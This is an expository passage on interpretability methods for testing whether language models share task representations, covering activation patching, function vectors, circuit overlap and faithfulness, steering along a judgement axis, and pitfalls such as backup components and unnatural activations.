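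To compare two tasks, a researcher can run the model on one task and patch in an activation stored from the other. For example, while the model reads "The capital of France is", the researcher replaces the residual stream at "France" with the residual stream at "Japan" from a prompt for the other task. If the model then answers "Tokyo", the patched activation carried the country in a form that the model can use for the capital task. The table gives invented probabilities of "Tokyo" for patches at three layers.

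| Layer | From "The capital of Japan" | From "The currency of Japan" | From "The number of letters in Japan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At layer 5, a patch from any prompt containing "Japan" works, so the result shows only that the prompts share a word. At layer 15, a patch from the currency task works, but one from the unrelated letter-counting task works much less well. This suggests that the capital and currency tasks both use a representation of the country that letter counting does not produce. At layer 25, even a patch from the same task fails, probably because information about the country has already reached later tokens.

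The country has to come after the words that identify the task, because a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. If the prompts began "Japan's capital" and "Japan's currency", the activations at "Japan" would be identical, and a patch from any task would work equally well. A successful test still covers only one step, because the model could look up capitals and currencies in different ways after identifying the country.

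### Function vectors

Patching can also locate the components that represent the task itself. Todd, Li and colleagues did this for over 40 simple tasks, such as giving opposites or translating words, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. They inserted this average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A head's causal score is this rise, averaged over prompts and tasks.

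The function vector for task A is the sum of the mean outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

$$v_A=\sum_{h\in\text{top heads}}\bar a_h^{A}$$

In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, they used the top ten. They tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model as it processed a new prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.

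| Model and addition | Examples with mismatched answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, mean activation of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The second row matters for cosine comparisons because they usually use the mean activation of a whole layer. Adding this mean had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. One reason may be that a layer's activation contains outputs only from heads up to that layer, so it can miss some of the ten heads. Other parts of the mean may also interfere with the task. Hendel and colleagues had more success with whole-layer activations, but they replaced the existing activation instead of adding to it. In either case, a high cosine between two whole-layer means could come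 from parts that do little to trigger the tasks.

The vectors also worked in unfamiliar text. When GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually", it almost never gave the opposite of x, but with the function vector for opposites it did so 61% of the time. However, Todd and colleagues chose one set of heads for all the tasks by averaging scores over them. Because every task's vector comes from the same heads by design, the shared heads are not evidence that any two tasks have a common mechanism.

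### The same task from examples and from instructions

A prompt can show a model several countries with their capitals, or it can ask for a country's capital. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two kinds of prompt produce the same function vector. They ranked the heads separately for example prompts and instruction prompts on about 50 simple tasks, then compared the top 20 in each ranking. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

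Two random sets of a and b heads out of N share ab/N heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so random sets would share an average of 400/1,024, or about 0.4 heads, and would share four or more in fewer than one in 2,000 draws. This baseline is too low if high-scoring heads come mainly from certain layers. If they all came from a quarter of the layers, random sets from those layers would share 1.6 heads on average, and four or more about 6% of the time. Drawing the random sets from the same layers as the real ones therefore gives a better baseline.

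Even in the shared heads, the average outputs for examples and instructions had lower cosine similarity than those for short and long instructions. The similarity generally rose in later layers.

Both kinds of vector affected the models' answers. Adding the instruction vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could mean they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

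Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. These always performed worse than the ordinary vectors. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less when heads found with instructions were combined with activations from examples than when heads found with examples were combined with activations from instructions. This difference would be unexpected if both kinds of prompt used a single mechanism. As a control, they used the heads with the lowest causal scores, which gave no improvement over the baseline.

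They conclude that examples and instructions activate partly overlapping mechanisms, but acknowledge that function vectors may miss a common representation. Their results also provide a baseline for comparing tasks. If two prompts for the same task share only four of their top 20 heads, an equally small overlap between two tasks is not evidence that the tasks differ.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found a representation that both kinds of prompt share. They identified the words that each head's output would make most likely if the model predicted directly from that output. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these words describe the task, such as "cities" for finding capitals or "opposite" for finding opposites. On average, examples and instructions shared 73% of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.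 A head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the task in at least 10% of prompts. The rule is lenient, but even if it selected 200 of the 1,024 heads for each kind of prompt, only about 20% would overlap by chance.

Patching gave independent support for a shared mechanism. Yang and colleagues inserted average activations from each kind of prompt into prompts without a task description, and the two had similar effects on accuracy. Activations from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of the heads. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

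These heads were largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model. The model therefore seems to represent a task in at least two ways, and whether two prompts or two tasks share a representation depends on which of these a researcher examines. Finding that two tasks use the same head doesn't show that they share a representation either. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words related to "cities" for the capital task and "companies" for a task about which company makes a product. The head may perform a similar function in both tasks, but it sends different information to later layers.

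### Representations that have little effect on the answer

Opiełka and colleagues compared causal scores directly with RSA. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, they tested concepts such as opposites and categories in two languages and in multiple-choice questions. They correlated the similarities between each head's outputs with an ideal table, as Pinier and colleagues did for whole layers. In this table, two prompts match if they involve the same concept. They call the sum of the three best heads' outputs a concept vector. Its average similarity was 0.8 between prompts for the same concept in different languages, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

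Function vectors depended more on the format. Multiple-choice prompts formed their own group, whatever concept they involved. Adding prompts in French and multiple-choice format to the patching experiment didn't solve this, since 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

Many heads that represented the concept clearly by RSA had low causal scores, which is direct evidence that a head's outputs can distinguish tasks well without contributing much to the answer. Concept vectors had some effect when the prompt mixed examples of opposites and translation, and they transferred between formats better than function vectors did. But they worked best at ten times their normal size, and had much weaker effects when the prompt contained no examples. This suggests that the model uses the concept information but needs more than that to produce an answer.

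The effect of a task representation also depends on the token it comes from. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to identify the task from activations at different positions in a prompt. In Gemma 3 models, the classifiers identified the task reliably throughout the context. But activations could make the model perform the task on a new prompt only if they came from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. A similarity profile at any other token may therefore compare activations that identify the tasks but cannot make the model perform them.

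The activation at the colon also failed for two counting tasks. Even after 32 examples, it restored less than half the accuracy that the model reached with the examples themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need steps that a single activation doesn't contain. If a patch at one token fails, the tasks may still share a mechanism that spans several tokens.

### Overlap between circuits

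Some studies compare whole circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were together and that Robert gave someone a ring, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it has to give the colour of one object from a list.

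In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover heads" copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, the name task uses some heads to direct the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses different heads to direct them towards the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked three of these colour-task heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

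Together the two circuits contained 32 heads, of which they shared 25 (78%). Random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads, or 4%. A further intervention gave stronger evidence. The heads that suppress the repeated name were also active in the colour task, but they suppressed all the colours without favouring the right one. When the researchers adjusted these heads and one other to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. The later part of the circuit can therefore respond to the same signal in both tasks, although the unmodified model doesn't use that signal effectively for colours.

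More recent results show that a high overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two methods that estimate the effects of patching many components at once. With one method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, calculated as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task.

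Much of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. The model has 28 feed-forward blocks and 672 attention heads, so two random sets of 70 components would have an overlap of about 0.05. If both sets contained all 28 feed-forward blocks and 42 random heads, their overlap would be about 0.28. Random sets used to estimate chance overlap should therefore match the circuits in component types as well as size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested each circuit's performance against 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and one could use similar sets to test overlap.

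Li and Subramani also switched off each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. They calculated a specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_{A,A}-\text{average over other tasks }B\text{ of }\Delta_{A,B}$$

Here Δ_{A,B} is the accuracy that task A loses when the researcher switches off task B's circuit. For circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks, a task lost almost as much accuracy without another task's circuit as without its own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other. These circuits therefore contain many general-purpose components. For example, one of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

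Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, so it is hard to identify one neuron circuit for a whole task and harder to compare it with another task's. The result for larger components doesn't hold for every task. Switching off the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

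Comparing connections can help distinguish circuits that use the same components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that different tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared more components than connections. This difference needs to be compared with the difference expected by chance, because even a small share of a model's connections can involve most of its components.

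A more direct test runs one task on another task's circuit. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) gives the model a clean prompt for task A, leaves the connections in task B's circuit intact, and patches corrupted activations into the rest. The faithfulness F(A, B) is the share of the difference between clean and corrupted performance that remains. Dividing it by F(A, A) adjusts for how well task A's own circuit works. If F(A, A) is 0.8 and F(A, B) is 0.6, B's circuit does 75% as well as A's on task A. But if F(A, A) is 0.1, an error of 0.05 in F(A, B) changes the ratio by 50 percentage points.

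Unlike overlap, faithfulness can differ by direction, and it can fall when a single essential component is missing. *PAHQ* (2025) describes earlier work by Hanna and colleagues in which circuits shared 90% of their components with a manually identified circuit, yet had a faithfulness as low as 0%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) resamples the test prompts to decide whether a drop in faithfulness is real. On sequence-completion tasks, resampling alone could change the same circuit's score by 2.8 to 7.5 points. A high score can also be misleading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit may score well because it leaves out components that normally work against the correct answer. One should therefore compare F(A, B) with the score from an unrelated task's circuit and check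 whether removing B's circuit harms A.

### A common axis for judgements

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, combined a similarity comparison with steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction). They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judge 175 statements about values, either by choosing to support or oppose them or by rating them from 0 to 9. For each format, they found the direction in which the activations varied most at each layer. They used the direction from layer 28 of 48, where the two formats' directions were most alike (correlation 0.76), as a "judgement axis".

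Pushing activations along the axis changed how the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, even though the axis came only from the value statements. The push also shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The result for neutral words rules out that the push merely made the model favor one answer position or disrupted it generally.

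The judgement axis also seemed to match one for factual truth. When the model judged statements about the order of letters in the alphabet, the statements' positions on the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. This does not show that the axes are nearly parallel, because positions on two axes at right angles would correlate perfectly if every true statement had the value 1 on both and every false statement had −1 on both. There is better evidence of a connection from steering, since moving the model along the judgement axis also changed its answers to factual questions.

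Some of the results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the axis makes the model more likely to produce positive words. This could shift headline classifications without affecting how the model understands the headlines. Having the model answer "apple" for positive and "banana" for negative would test this. The changes in numerical ratings and written arguments are harder to explain this way. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it often gave a coherent argument based on a false claim, such as that "i" comes before "h". The evidence therefore supports the claim that the axis influences several kinds of judgement, but not that the model evaluates values, headlines and facts by the same steps.

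### Backup components and unnatural activations

Removing a component may have no effect if another component takes over. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one head in a corrupted run repairs the answer, but removing one from a clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, removing one breaks the answer and restoring one doesn't repair it. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions and test groups of components as well as single ones.

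Redundancy also complicates comparisons between circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes strong non-uniqueness, in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve a model's performance on the same task. A search might then find one circuit for task A and the other for task B, even though the model uses both circuits for both tasks. Repeating the search on one task, with different prompts and starting conditions, shows how much overlap to expect when the task hasn't changed.

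Interventions can also create activations that the model never normally produces. Setting a head's output to zero may disrupt later layers just because that output is never near zero. Replacing the output with its average, or with the head's output on another prompt, is often safer, though an average of very different activations can also be unusual. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

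Strong steering has the same problem. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for Python while a model was writing JavaScript, a moderate increase made it switch to Python in 90% of cases, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python". In the judgement study, stronger steering in either direction also made sound arguments less common. To tell a specific effect from general damage, researchers can try several strengths, compare the size of the altered activations with their normal range, and steer equally strongly in random directions. They should also measure accuracy on an unrelated task. If accuracy falls as much there as on the two tasks being compared, the intervention is not evidence of a mechanism specific to those two.
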